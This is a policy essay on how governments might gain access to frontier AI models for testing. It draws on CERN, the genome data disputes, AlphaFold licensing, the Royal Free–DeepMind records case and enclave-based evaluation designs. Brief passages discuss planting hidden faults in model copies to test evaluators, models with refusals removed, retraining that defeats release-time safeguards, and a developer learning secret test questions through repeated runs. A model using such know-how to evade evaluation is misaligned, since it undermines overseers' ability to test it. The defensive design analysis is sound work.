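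Although the project was meant to reduce dependence on Microsoft, CERN then moved its mailboxes from a Microsoft system on its own premises to Microsoft's cloud, in stages from September 2022 to mid-2023.

Purcell reports in *Three-year MALT project comes to a close* that the project still cut waste, found some alternatives and secured better deals from important suppliers. A credible threat to leave probably helped in those negotiations, even though CERN didn't carry it out for email. A laboratory that could switch to an open-weight AI model, even a somewhat worse one, would have a similar advantage in negotiating with its supplier.

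Owning the computers was not enough to protect CERN, whose old mail system had also run on its own premises. Los Alamos likewise controls its supercomputer but depends on its agreement with OpenAI to keep using the model there.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Several groups have proposed that governments build an AI laboratory on CERN's pattern. They mean quite different things by it.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single, highly secure international facility for the most advanced AI and a ban on such work everywhere else. Governments would not need access to private frontier models, because the ban would rule those models out. The proposal would need the agreement of the countries whose companies lead the field, which makes it by far the hardest version to bring about.

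The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a more modest plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in January 2025. It proposes a laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with European countries at the core and different levels of membership for trusted partners. The plan puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The average annual cost would be eight or nine times what CERN's members pay each year. If the laboratory's members split the cost in the same proportions as CERN's members do, Germany would owe more than €2 billion a year.

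European leaders have invoked CERN more than they have copied its design. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared CERN to her plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The plan included €20 billion to help finance them. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of the bloc's supercomputing programme so that it could support gigafactories. Consortia of public and private investors would build the centres, and companies would be among the users, so a gigafactory is closer to shared equipment than to a laboratory like CERN, with its own staff and research programme.

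Two smaller schemes more closely resemble CERN's scientific side. In November 2025 the Commission started RAISE, a €107 million pilot to pool computing, data and talent for AI in science. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres, began work on open language models in 2025. Its budget is about €37 million, roughly a thousandth of what the think tank thought a frontier laboratory would need. None of these schemes has a treaty like CERN's or a budget on the scale of the 2025 blueprint.

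### What a public model would and would not reveal

If governments built a frontier model, their evaluators could have full access to the weights, the training data, the failed experiments and the staff who ran them. Governments could also decide whether to release the model. It would be very useful for improving safety tests, because researchers could run experiments that private developers rarely let outsiders run. For example, they could plant a hidden fault in a copy, give other teams different levels of access, and count how often each team found it.

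But none of this would give governments access to private models. A company's model has different training data, different safeguards and quite possibly different faults, so if the public model passed its safety tests, that would be weak evidence that the company's model is safe. The public laboratory might even draw skilled people away from the government offices that test private models.

The most obvious objection is cost, though supporters can reply that a public laboratory need not match the largest company. A model a year behind the frontier would be good enough for much of the work on testing methods, but less useful for finding out what the newest abilities are, which is what governments most want to know.

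CERN's decision-making is also slow by the standards of AI. In May 2026 its Council asked management to prepare a decision on the next accelerator, and members hope to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in that time. But an AI laboratory's council could set a budget and safety limits and leave other decisions, such as whether to approve each training run, to a director. CERN's treaty already lets its Council delegate powers in this way.

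Secrecy is a harder problem, because CERN has to make its results generally available and may not do work for military requirements. Openness suits particle physics, but publishing the weights of a model that was good at cyberattacks would let attackers use it. A new treaty could require the laboratory to publish its methods and safety findings while keeping dangerous weights private. Somebody would then have to decide what counted as dangerous, and the laboratory would lose some of the openness that makes CERN an attractive example.

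National rivalry makes such a treaty harder to agree on. CERN's members share results in fundamental physics, which have little immediate military value, but CERN's treaty still lets each state withhold information for its own security. Governments that see AI as a source of military and economic power would probably use such an exemption often. Supporters answer that not every country has to join at the start, and CERN began as a purely European body. A European laboratory could work without the United States or China, but it would have no special claim on the American companies that make most of the leading closed models.

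Companies come to openlab because CERN has unusually demanding work and a famous name, and they accept CERN's people as testers. This suggests a less ambitious use for public machines. A government that pays for part of a gigafactory could require any developer that trains a frontier model there to grant evaluation access. The requirement would affect only developers that wanted the computing time, and the largest developers have their own data centres.

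## What genomics partnerships released and what they withheld

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was a public effort by laboratories in six countries to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. In the 1990s, its funders began requiring laboratories that took their grants to publish human DNA sequences almost as fast as their machines produced them. This rule came under strain when a company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence the same genome and sell access to the data.

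### The Bermuda rules

About 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda in February 1996 to plan the main phase of sequencing. American policy at the time gave laboratories six months to release their data, according to NHGRI (2003), the US government's genome research institute. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had been sequencing a worm's DNA, proposed instead that large centres automatically release every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters, preferably every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases at once.

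*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to worm biologists, who shared early data to catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work. Daily release also made it harder to patent a gene whose function nobody knew, because a patent has to cover something new. Some companies also wanted to make such patents harder to get. In 1994 the drug maker Merck, worried that rivals' patents would block its research, announced that it would pay for a public index of gene fragments. Waterston's laboratory had released about 163,000 of them by August 1995.

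Maynard Olson, a geneticist who boycotted the Bermuda meeting, said laboratories needed more than 24 hours to work out whether a machine was running properly. Craig Venter, who later led Celera, and his colleague Mark Adams objected to making every laboratory release its data nightly, before anyone had reviewed it. The Sanger Centre, the main British laboratory, dealt with these reasonable worries by labelling its early data as incomplete and possibly wrong.

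The rules had no legal force of their own, and most people in the room could not commit their governments. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and both wrote versions of the rules into their grants in 1996. (NIH could discourage patents but not forbid them, because US law lets grant recipients patent their inventions.)

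The funders also pressed countries they did not fund. The German research ministry had promised eight companies three months of privileged access to its laboratories' data. In March 1997 two American officials warned the ministry that if this arrangement continued, Germany was "not, in fact, participating" in the project. By the next year's meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories. It later said it could not trace any patents to the companies' head start.

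Compliance was patchy, and in 1997 some centres still released data only every three months. But late data were easy to notice because everyone knew which stretches of the genome each centre had claimed. Each centre's new claims were limited to about three times what it had released the year before. The centres also agreed to exchange raw data so that others could reassemble it and look for errors. The project therefore had a form of audit right and a penalty for lateness, neither of which appears in NIST's template for AI companies.

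### The talks with Celera

Celera started in 1998 with a plan to sequence the human genome within three years. It progressed quickly enough that the leaders of the public project considered joining forces with it. The two sides met at Dulles airport, near Washington, on 29 December 1999.

The public negotiators were ready to give Celera exclusive rights over the merged data for six to 12 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*. Celera wanted exclusive rights to supply commercial users for up to five years, covering later improvements by public researchers. It also wanted control of some commercial uses, such as chips that test thousands of genes at once. An NHGRI archive note, *Celera, 10/99--2/00, 2000* (2000), adds that the public side wanted non-commercial websites to distribute the data, while Celera wanted all internet access to go through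 its own site.

The talks collapsed in March 2000, after the Wellcome Trust released a letter rejecting Celera's terms. Tony White, who ran Celera's parent company, called the offer of six to 12 months "pretty meaningless" and said sending the letter to the press was "slimy".

Public negotiators could walk away because their project had its own sequence and could finish without a deal. The project had already read more than twice as many letters of DNA as Celera, according to the Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000). A deal would still have saved time and let each side check the other's work. The Sanger statement gives Celera's demand as up to four years, not five.

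Daily release weakened the public side's position in one respect. Celera could download the public data without signing anything, and it did. *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, the paper that Celera published in 2001, reports that the company's own data covered the genome 5.11 times over on average. Public data added another 2.9, so they supplied about 36% of the total:

2.9 / (5.11 + 2.9) ≈ 0.36

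The public project gave away, on principle, something it might have traded. Trading it would almost certainly have broken the rule the project was defending.

### Celera's terms in Science

The journal *Science* normally required authors to deposit DNA sequences in GenBank or a related public database. It made an exception for Celera and let the company keep the data on its own website. California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online* summarised the final terms in February 2001:

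- Academic researchers could download a limited amount each week for free, if they registered and promised not to pass the data to competing database companies.
- They could get the whole sequence on disc if a senior university official also signed the request.
- They could publish, patent and license whatever they discovered.
- Scientists at companies could look at the data but not use them commercially.
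- *Science* would hold a full copy in escrow, as security in case Celera broke the agreement.

The Progress Educational Trust reported that the weekly download limit was one million letters. Celera's sequence was 2.91 billion letters long, so downloading all of it would have taken about 56 years. The limit would not have affected someone studying a single gene, but anyone who wanted to compare whole genomes needed the signed request. Company scientists who wanted to verify the paper had to sign a separate agreement, according to *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001).

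Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute called the deal "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology" (Smaglik 2000). Harold Varmus, a former head of NIH, worried that academics would ask for the same exception. *Science*'s editor, Donald Kennedy, maintained that the terms met the journal's policy because other researchers could check the results.

The journal had some power over Celera, which wanted the standing of a scientific publication and had to open its data to get it. But a journal that wants a famous paper is poorly placed to enforce its rules. Sulston said the deal led the public project to publish separately, in *Nature*. The dispute also prompted a National Research Council review, *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003). Its committee concluded that authors should make available anything integral to a paper, including software and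 data, in a form that lets others check it and build on it.

The escrow copy is the term most worth borrowing for AI. If an independent body held a sealed copy of the model that an agency tested, another evaluator could check a disputed finding even after the agency returned its own. The sealed copy would need much better protection than Celera's data did.

### The cost of a temporary restriction

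Celera's exclusivity ended when the public project sequenced the remaining genes itself. Until then, drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to its data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, although everyone expected the data to be public by 2003.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured how this short delay affected later research. About 1,700 genes, or 6% of the total, were available only from Celera for a time. By 2009, about 3% of them had led to a genetic test that patients could buy, compared with 5.4% of the other genes sequenced in the same year.

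This gap alone does not prove that the restrictions did harm, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early and left Celera with less promising ones. So Williams also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research interest in the genes did not predict which group they fell into. Annual publications on the two groups soon evened out, but knowledge about what the genes do stayed roughly a year behind for the later group. Across all her tests, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

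She did not try to measure whether Celera's competition made the public project finish sooner, a benefit that could have outweighed the loss. The study still suggests that even a short restriction with a known end date can do harm.

### UK Biobank's exclusive periods

UK Biobank, a British research charity, has several times given companies early access to data in exchange for money. It holds DNA samples and health records from about 500,000 volunteers and lets approved researchers study them. It could not easily afford to sequence every volunteer's DNA, so it let companies pay for the sequencing and gave them the results first.

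Sequencing at UK Biobank began with exomes, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. The drug companies Regeneron and GSK backed the sequencing of the first 50,000 volunteers. Regeneron (2019) announced in March that the data had been returned to UK Biobank for other researchers to use, after a "brief exclusive research period" for the two companies. Regeneron and seven other drug companies then funded the rest. UK Biobank released exome data on more than 470,000 people to approved researchers through a cloud platform that it controls.

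Whole-genome sequencing came next and cost £200 million. Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson paid half, and the Wellcome Trust and the British government's research funding body, UKRI, paid the rest. UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data* reports that the companies got nine months of exclusive access in return.

Nine months falls inside the range that Celera had dismissed as meaningless, but the drug companies were in a weaker bargaining position than Celera. Celera could sequence a genome with its own machines and DNA from five people, but no drug company could easily recruit half a million volunteers and then wait years for some of them to fall ill. UK Biobank already had these volunteers, so it could set a short period and require the companies to return the data.

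UK Biobank also kept some influence during the exclusive period. AbbVie, Biogen and Pfizer used their early access to about 300,000 exomes to build a public website that links rare genetic variants to diseases, and they posted a paper about it. UK Biobank's *Availability of exome sequence data* explains that the companies temporarily withdrew the paper at its request, although the results were valid and stayed online. The companies agreed to the withdrawal, so UK Biobank's influence was not quite a right of control. But few AI evaluators could get a developer to withdraw a paper until outsiders had the data behind it.

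Testing a frontier model before release would reverse the order of access, with the government going before the public. The useful part of UK Biobank's arrangement is the fixed period, which Executive Order 14409 does not guarantee to government testers.

### AlphaFold and its database

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Reliable predictions are valuable to biologists because working out a single shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2021, DeepMind and the publicly funded European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened a free database of the predictions.

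The database now covers more than 200 million proteins, and over three million people have used it. When the partners renewed their agreement in October 2025, EMBL reported that they had updated the database to match newer protein records and added alternative forms of some proteins. They also released the sequence alignments behind each prediction. These are the model's main input, so a researcher who doubts a prediction can check them and run the model again.

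In March 2026, a further update with the chip maker NVIDIA and Seoul National University added 1.7 million high-confidence predictions of pairs of identical proteins bound together. *AlphaFold Database now includes millions of protein complex structures* (2026) reports that the partners had calculated about 30 million complexes in all.

*New AlphaFold Database entry pages*, from EMBL-EBI, says the licence lets anyone copy and reuse the data, including for profit, if they give credit. DeepMind cannot withdraw that permission from people who already have a copy. If the company lost interest, EMBL-EBI could keep hosting the existing predictions. It could also make new ones, because DeepMind has published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which made most of the existing predictions.

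DeepMind withheld more of the training process. Its papers describe the methods and the data, most of which came from public archives, but it did not publish the training code for AlphaFold 2. An academic group called OpenFold later rebuilt that code. DeepMind's failed runs and internal decisions remain private, as they do at nearly every AI developer.

### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind was much less open with AlphaFold 3 than with the previous version. It published the new model in *Nature* in May 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company, which designs drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, so it is more useful for finding medicines and therefore more valuable to keep private.

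At launch, researchers could use the model only through a DeepMind server, which allowed a small number of predictions a day for non-commercial work. The server accepted only a limited list of small molecules, so academics could not try out their own drug candidates. The paper described the algorithm but did not include the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter of protest. One of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, said he had asked for the code and never received it.

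*Nature* made much the same exception for DeepMind that *Science* had made for Celera, and for a similar reason. DeepMind said it wanted to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's commercial interests. *Nature* also cited biosecurity as one factor it considers when authors want to withhold code.

After the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. The code is free for non-commercial use. Academics have to apply for the weights, and Google decides who gets them. Recipients may not pass the weights to other organisations or use the model's predictions to train a competing model.

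By then other groups were building their own versions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released one, Boltz-1, the same month, with weights that companies could also use. As with Celera, outsiders weakened the restriction by reproducing what the company had withheld. They could do so because the main training data were public and the model was fairly cheap to train. A government that wanted to reproduce a frontier language model would have neither public training data nor a low training cost.

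### AlphaGenome

AlphaGenome predicts how a change in DNA will affect the processes that switch genes on and off. When it launched in 2025, researchers could send it queries but could not download it, and DeepMind planned a full release for later, as BiopharmaTrend reported. Anyone can now download the weights from the website Hugging Face after accepting the terms, without waiting for approval.

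Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) makes the code open and the weights free for non-commercial use. Universities and government bodies may modify the weights and share them with other non-commercial organisations. But the licence is revocable. Google can change the terms, usually with 14 days' notice. It can also end a user's access and require the user to delete every copy, and breaking the rules is only one of the possible reasons. (Google's own liability is limited to $500.)

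In September 2026 DeepMind added the AlphaGenome Atlas, a set of ready-made predictions for all nine billion possible single-letter changes to the genome (each of its three billion letters could change to any of three others). *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) reports that a researcher who applied it to data from more than 54,000 UK Biobank volunteers found 22% more genetic associations outside the protein-coding regions. The Atlas is free for non-commercial use, and DeepMind plans to offer commercial access through Google Cloud, according to The Next Web's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (2026). Public data thus helped demonstrate the value of a product that the company intends to sell.

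| | AlphaFold 2 and its database | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Free for any use, with credit | Free from a server for non-commercial use | Free for non-commercial use |
| Code | Open, except for training | Non-commercial, after six months | Open |
| Weights | Open | For academics whom Google approves | Non-commercial; Google can revoke |
| Training records | Published description | Published description | Published description |
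| Could a public institute inspect or change the model? | Yes | It could run an approved copy, within Google's terms | Yes, until Google ends its permission |

### What open predictions reveal about danger

Because the predictions in the AlphaFold database are published, anyone can check them against protein shapes that laboratories work out by experiment. Thousands of such comparisons show where the model is accurate and where it is not.

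The AlphaFold database contains only the structures that EMBL-EBI and DeepMind chose to predict. When they expanded it in 2022, they left out viral proteins, so nobody could use it to judge how well AlphaFold handled them. Researchers could still test this because they had the model's weights, and a group in Seoul later published about 350,000 predicted structures of viral proteins.

Outside evaluators would learn even less from a frontier model's published outputs. A developer will not publish its model's best advice on making a pathogen, and an unreleased model may have no published outputs. Accuracy is also easier to test than danger, because an experiment can show whether a predicted shape is right.

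Evaluators who have a model's weights can test it for danger directly, though a licence can still restrict that testing. The AlphaGenome terms list attempts to get round safety filters among the dangerous and malicious activities they ban. Google might well not object to a government safety test, but the terms make no exception for one.

Publishing weights helps attackers as well as evaluators. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released the weights of its genome model Evo 2 in 2025. It had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be poor at designing them. Other researchers then fine-tuned the model on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. Predicting sequences is a long way from designing a working virus, but the result shows that a precaution taken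 before release may stop working once anyone can retrain the model.

### The case for staged release

A developer can respond to this risk by widening access in stages and checking for problems before each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November, and released the largest after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. AlphaGenome similarly moved from a query service to downloadable weights.

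The argument for offering server access before releasing the weights is that nobody can recall published weights. Google can order users to delete AlphaGenome's weights, but it has no practical way to make an anonymous attacker comply. During the server stage, Google can monitor how people use the model and can still change its decision to release the weights if it finds a problem.

The objection is that delay can hold back research, and a company may want it for reasons other than safety. Williams's results suggest that some research held back by a year of restricted access never catches up. AlphaFold 3 was available only through a server for its first six months, partly to protect a drug business, and outsiders can't easily tell a commercial delay from a cautious one. GPT-2 is not very reassuring either, because it was too weak to do much damage, and OpenAI would have had trouble detecting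 misuse of versions that people ran on their own computers.

A developer could address most of this by committing in advance to how long each stage will last, what evaluators will test during it, and which results would postpone the next. Scientists would then know when to expect the weights, as UK Biobank's researchers know when the companies' nine months end, and a company that extended the delay would have to cite a finding. Government evaluators would still need access before the first stage, because even a model whose weights stay on the developer's server can help someone attack a computer network on the day it launches.

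## Audits and secure research environments

A government evaluator who can use a model only on its developer's server must trust the developer about much of what she cannot see. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals in Britain's public health service, had a similar problem when it shared its own data with a company. In 2015 it gave Google DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records and then depended on the company to know what was happening to them.

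### Eight pages for 1.6 million patients

Clinicians at the trust approached DeepMind in July 2015 about software for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that has few symptoms at first. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that alerts a doctor or nurse when a blood test suggests the condition. The app, which used no machine learning, applied a formula that the NHS had already published and showed the result next to the patient's history.

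The trust and Google UK signed an information-sharing agreement at the end of September. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, found that its eight pages allowed far more than a kidney app. Google could also build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". No clause kept it from applying AI to the records, and DeepMind's public promise never to link them to Google accounts had little or no legal footing in the text. (Hodson had broken the story as a reporter at New Scientist.)

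The records identified the patients and went back five years. They included every blood test, along with admissions for problems unrelated to the kidneys, such as broken bones. By the trust's own figure, acute kidney injury affects a little more than one inpatient in six, so most of these patients would probably never need the app.

DeepMind completed a standard NHS self-assessment of its computer security. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, reviewed the form in December, a month after the data transfer began, and later inspected the data centre. The security was satisfactory, but NHS Digital had no remit to ask whether the trust should have sent the records. DeepMind and the trust began a privacy assessment only after they had signed the agreement, and they did not consult the data protection, health research or medical devices regulators before the transfer.

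The trust does not seem to have made much use of whatever inspection rights it had on paper. Powles and Hodson found no written evidence that DeepMind would act only on the trust's instructions. The trust's replies to investigators and to freedom of information requests never showed any specific understanding of how the company was processing the data.

### The logs in the second agreement

On 29 April 2016, New Scientist revealed the extent of the data covered by the agreement. That November, the trust and DeepMind replaced it with a five-year agreement that they expected to cover about two million records.

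The new arrangement had much better provision for audit. According to *Key Q&A for media*, a briefing on the deal, DeepMind would log every access to patient data and its own staff would review the logs regularly. The trust and a panel of outside reviewers could examine them as well. At the end, DeepMind would return the data or destroy it. (The briefing carried the heading "Confidential – Not for publication". The public can read it because the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of patient data, released it in response to a request in 2017.)

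DeepMind (2016) also promised a system that would let the trust continually check who looked at a record, when, where and for what purpose. In March 2017 it announced more of the design, which would make the log hard to alter afterwards. Such systems generally rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If each new log entry includes a hash of the earlier ones, the hashes in all later entries will no longer match when someone rewrites an old entry.

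A log like this could catch an engineer who looked up a neighbour's blood tests. It would have been little help with the original problem, because the agreement provided for the transfer of all those records, so even a perfect log of 2015 would have shown many authorised events. A log also doesn't record what happens to copies outside the system, and somebody at the trust has to read it.

### What the Information Commissioner found

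On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) summarises the findings, which concerned four of the Act's principles:

- The trust had not been open enough with patients about the use of their data.
- It had supplied more records than was necessary or proportionate.
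- It had not given patients enough information about the processing.
- Its contract "did not go far enough" to hold DeepMind to the minimum data and to limited purposes.

The Commissioner could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but instead required it to sign an undertaking. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment, and commission an outside audit. It could keep using Streams in the meantime. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) expresses doubt that a fine was available, because the law allowed fines only for failures likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

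The Commissioner ruled against the trust alone, treating it as the data controller and DeepMind as the processor. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued before the ruling that DeepMind was at least arguably a joint controller, because it made so many of the decisions itself. If they were right, the law placed all the responsibility on the party that understood the technology less. DeepMind (2017) conceded that the first agreement "could have been much more detailed".

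The decisive check therefore came from data protection law, and the contract mattered mainly as evidence. But enforcement depended on outsiders. A reporter found out what the agreement covered, then the campaign group medConfidential complained to the Commissioner and the National Data Guardian in June 2016, as it recalled in *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017).

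*Freedom of Information Request* (2017), from the National Data Guardian's office, records that she first wrote to the trust on 12 May 2016, and that the trust and DeepMind agreed to attend a meeting of her advisory panel that month. A letter of 26 August was answered on 25 November, with 11 attachments that included the old and new agreements. In February 2017 she told the trust that it had used an inappropriate legal basis. The ruling came about 20 months after the data transfers began, when the trust had already been using the app on its wards for half a year.

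### DeepMind's reviewers and the trust's auditors

DeepMind had appointed its own panel of nine reviewers in 2016, including doctors, a former member of parliament and a venture capitalist. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published its first report two days after the Commissioner's ruling.

The panel had better formal terms than most evaluators of AI models. Its members signed no confidentiality agreement, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and read the unredacted contracts. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to spend on any experts they chose, without asking the company.

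The panel paid First Base, a security firm, which spent two weeks examining the app and its servers and went into the data centre. It found 11 weaknesses, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. The panel also hired a lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve, who concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and had not broken its agreement with the trust. Any remaining problem was therefore legally the trust's. The panel had no role in reviewing the trust and did not discuss the matter with it, so the panel did not investigate further.

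That is an awkward place for an audit to stop, because the main fault lay in what one side had agreed to give the other. The panel did criticise the original agreement as unclear. It may have understood the company's technical work less well than its access suggests. Quartz reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data. The panel's budget was perhaps a tenth to a fifth of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for the lightest audit of a frontier AI company. The panel also existed because DeepMind chose to have one. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, and the panel ended with the move.

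The audit that the Commissioner had required came out in June 2018. The trust commissioned it from the law firm Linklaters, which concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. Royal Free London reported that Linklaters had found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, under the trust's direction, and had found nothing to cast doubt on its security. DeepMind's account, *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018), mentions three recommendations that concerned the company. One was that DeepMind should have a duty to tell the trust if it thought an instruction was unlawful.

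Linklaters seems to have reached a more favourable conclusion than the Commissioner partly because it looked at the current arrangements and partly because it used a different test. It asked whether sharing the records would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The National Data Guardian (2018) objected that the right question was what patients would reasonably expect. She also thought that Linklaters relied too heavily on a case about anonymised data decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. She still did not accept that testing an app on 1.6 million identifiable records counted as caring for those patients.

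The auditors and the Guardian judged the same arrangement by different standards, though nobody in the dispute accused anyone of hiding facts. The audited party had chosen the auditors. The Commissioner closed the matter in July 2019, when she accepted that the trust had done everything in its undertaking.

| | What they could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Its own records; from 2016, logs of DeepMind's access | Instruct DeepMind and renegotiate |
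| NHS Digital | DeepMind's security form and the data centre | Approve the security |
| DeepMind's panel | Full contracts, the company's staff and systems | Publish and recommend |
| National Data Guardian | Documents and answers from the trust | Advise |
| Information Commissioner | The evidence from her investigation | Rule on the law and require changes |
| Linklaters | The trust's current arrangements with DeepMind | Report and recommend |
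| Patients | Very little before the press reports | Complain |

### Bringing researchers to the data

The trust sent its data to the company and then tried to supervise from a distance. In a secure research environment, the owner instead keeps the data on a computer system it controls, and outsiders analyse them there.

Genomics England, a company owned by the British government, runs a secure research environment for the DNA and health records of patients who agreed to take part in research. A scientist first applies for access, and Genomics England checks who she is, where she works and what she wants to study. She then logs in to a remote desktop that contains the data, with names and addresses removed, and software for analysing the data. The system records what she does. She cannot copy files directly to her laptop. To take out a table or chart for a paper, she submits it to an "airlock",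 where staff check that it contains nothing about an individual patient.

That last check is harder than it looks because a reviewer has to consider earlier exports as well as the current one. Suppose a researcher exports the number of people in a district who have a certain disease, which is 41. The next week she exports the number for the same district without the residents of one small street, which is 40. Either number would be harmless alone, but someone who has both knows that one person on that street has the disease.

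In April 2026 the technology minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons that sellers had advertised UK Biobank volunteers' data on Alibaba's shopping sites in China. At least one listing appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, though without their names or addresses. UK Biobank traced the data to three research institutions with approved access. Their contracts forbade them to pass the data on, but UK Biobank's research platform had not blocked them from taking it out. UK Biobank cut off the three institutions' access and closed the platform while it tightened its controls on exports.

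The failure is only weak evidence against secure environments in general, because the weak point was UK Biobank's reliance on a promise. Even a system with approved users and full logs needs technical controls that prevent users from removing data without permission.

An environment like this would have prevented some of the Royal Free's problems. DeepMind could have tested Streams on the trust's own machines, with the trust deciding which records the app could reach. The trust would still have needed a lawful reason to use the records, and patients would still have wanted to know about that use. By the time of the panel's first report, DeepMind had also created a large set of simulated hospital records for developers, which showed that it could do some testing without real patients' data.

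### Hiding both the model and the questions

The developer of a frontier model is in Genomics England's position. It owns the model it is protecting and would like evaluators to come to the company. The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe is roughly a secure research environment for a model.

The comparison between secure research environments and frontier model testing fails because government evaluators have secrets too. A geneticist rarely minds if Genomics England sees her code. A government evaluator may have classified questions about nerve agents, or ordinary questions that become useless once the developer can train on them. NNSA and Anthropic avoided this problem by testing a classifier on invented prompts. A more general solution would run the government's questions on the company's model in a computing environment that neither side can inspect.

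Such a test could run as follows.

1. *Agree on the program.* The two sides settle on code that will load the model, ask the questions, mark the answers and write out a result. Both read it and record its hash.
2. *Commit the material.* The company sends the agency a hash of the weights, and the agency sends the company a hash of its question file. Neither can now swap its material without the other noticing. (The agency should add some random text to its file first. Otherwise a company that guessed the questions could confirm the guess by computing the same hash.)
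3. *Start the isolated hardware.* The program runs in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chips encrypt, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it.
4. *Check the attestation.* The chip issues a signed statement, called an attestation, with a hash of the software it has loaded. The key that signs it comes from the chip's manufacturer. Each side checks that the hash is the one they agreed on.
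5. *Unlock the material.* Only then does each side release the key that decrypts its own files inside the enclave. The program checks both files against the hashes from step 2.
6. *Run the test and release the result.* The agreed output leaves with a signature and the hashes of the code, the model and the questions. The enclave erases everything else.

For example, an agency could test a company's model on 400 questions about culturing pathogens, with the total score as the only output. The agency would learn that the model got, say, 312 right. The company could learn the score too, and neither would see the other's material. If anyone disputed the result a year later, the hashes would show whether a rerun used the same model and questions.

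The two sides would also have to limit the number of test runs, for the same reason that Genomics England has to watch for overlapping tables. A company that could repeat the test 50 times, retraining its model slightly each time, would learn which subjects changed the score and therefore a good deal about the questions, even without seeing them.

A single score is not enough for some purposes. No fixed list of questions would have produced CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example. An evaluator doing this kind of work needs to read the replies as they come. The enclave could encrypt the replies so that she can read them and the company cannot, since the company mainly wants to protect the weights. But a model with its refusals removed may write things that the company does not want anyone to have, so the company might reasonably want a say in what leaves the enclave.

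### OpenMined's pilots and its agreement with CAISI

OpenMined, the non-profit that signed a CRADA with CAISI, has worked for years on a more conventional version of this idea. Its main tool is PySyft, a free program that lets a researcher analyse data, which ExecutiveGov describes as non-public, without seeing or obtaining a copy. The data's owner first publishes a fake data set with the same structure. The researcher writes and debugs her code on the fake data, then submits the code to the owner. If the owner approves it, PySyft runs it on the real data and returns the result.

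In one set of pilots, outside researchers used PySyft to study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. This arrangement protects the system's owner well, but the owner reads the researcher's code before it runs, so it would not suit an evaluator whose code contained secret questions.

OpenMined therefore tried a version with a secure enclave, working with Anthropic and UK AISI. They used GPT-2, a small, openly available model, in place of a secret one, and public questions in place of secret ones. The pilot showed that the steps worked together on real hardware. It did not test whether they would still work when somebody had a reason to cheat, or with a model hundreds or thousands of times larger.

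CAISI announced its agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will research ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential. NIST's reasons for confidentiality include intellectual property and national security, so the methods could in principle be used in the tests that CAISI runs under its agreements with developers.

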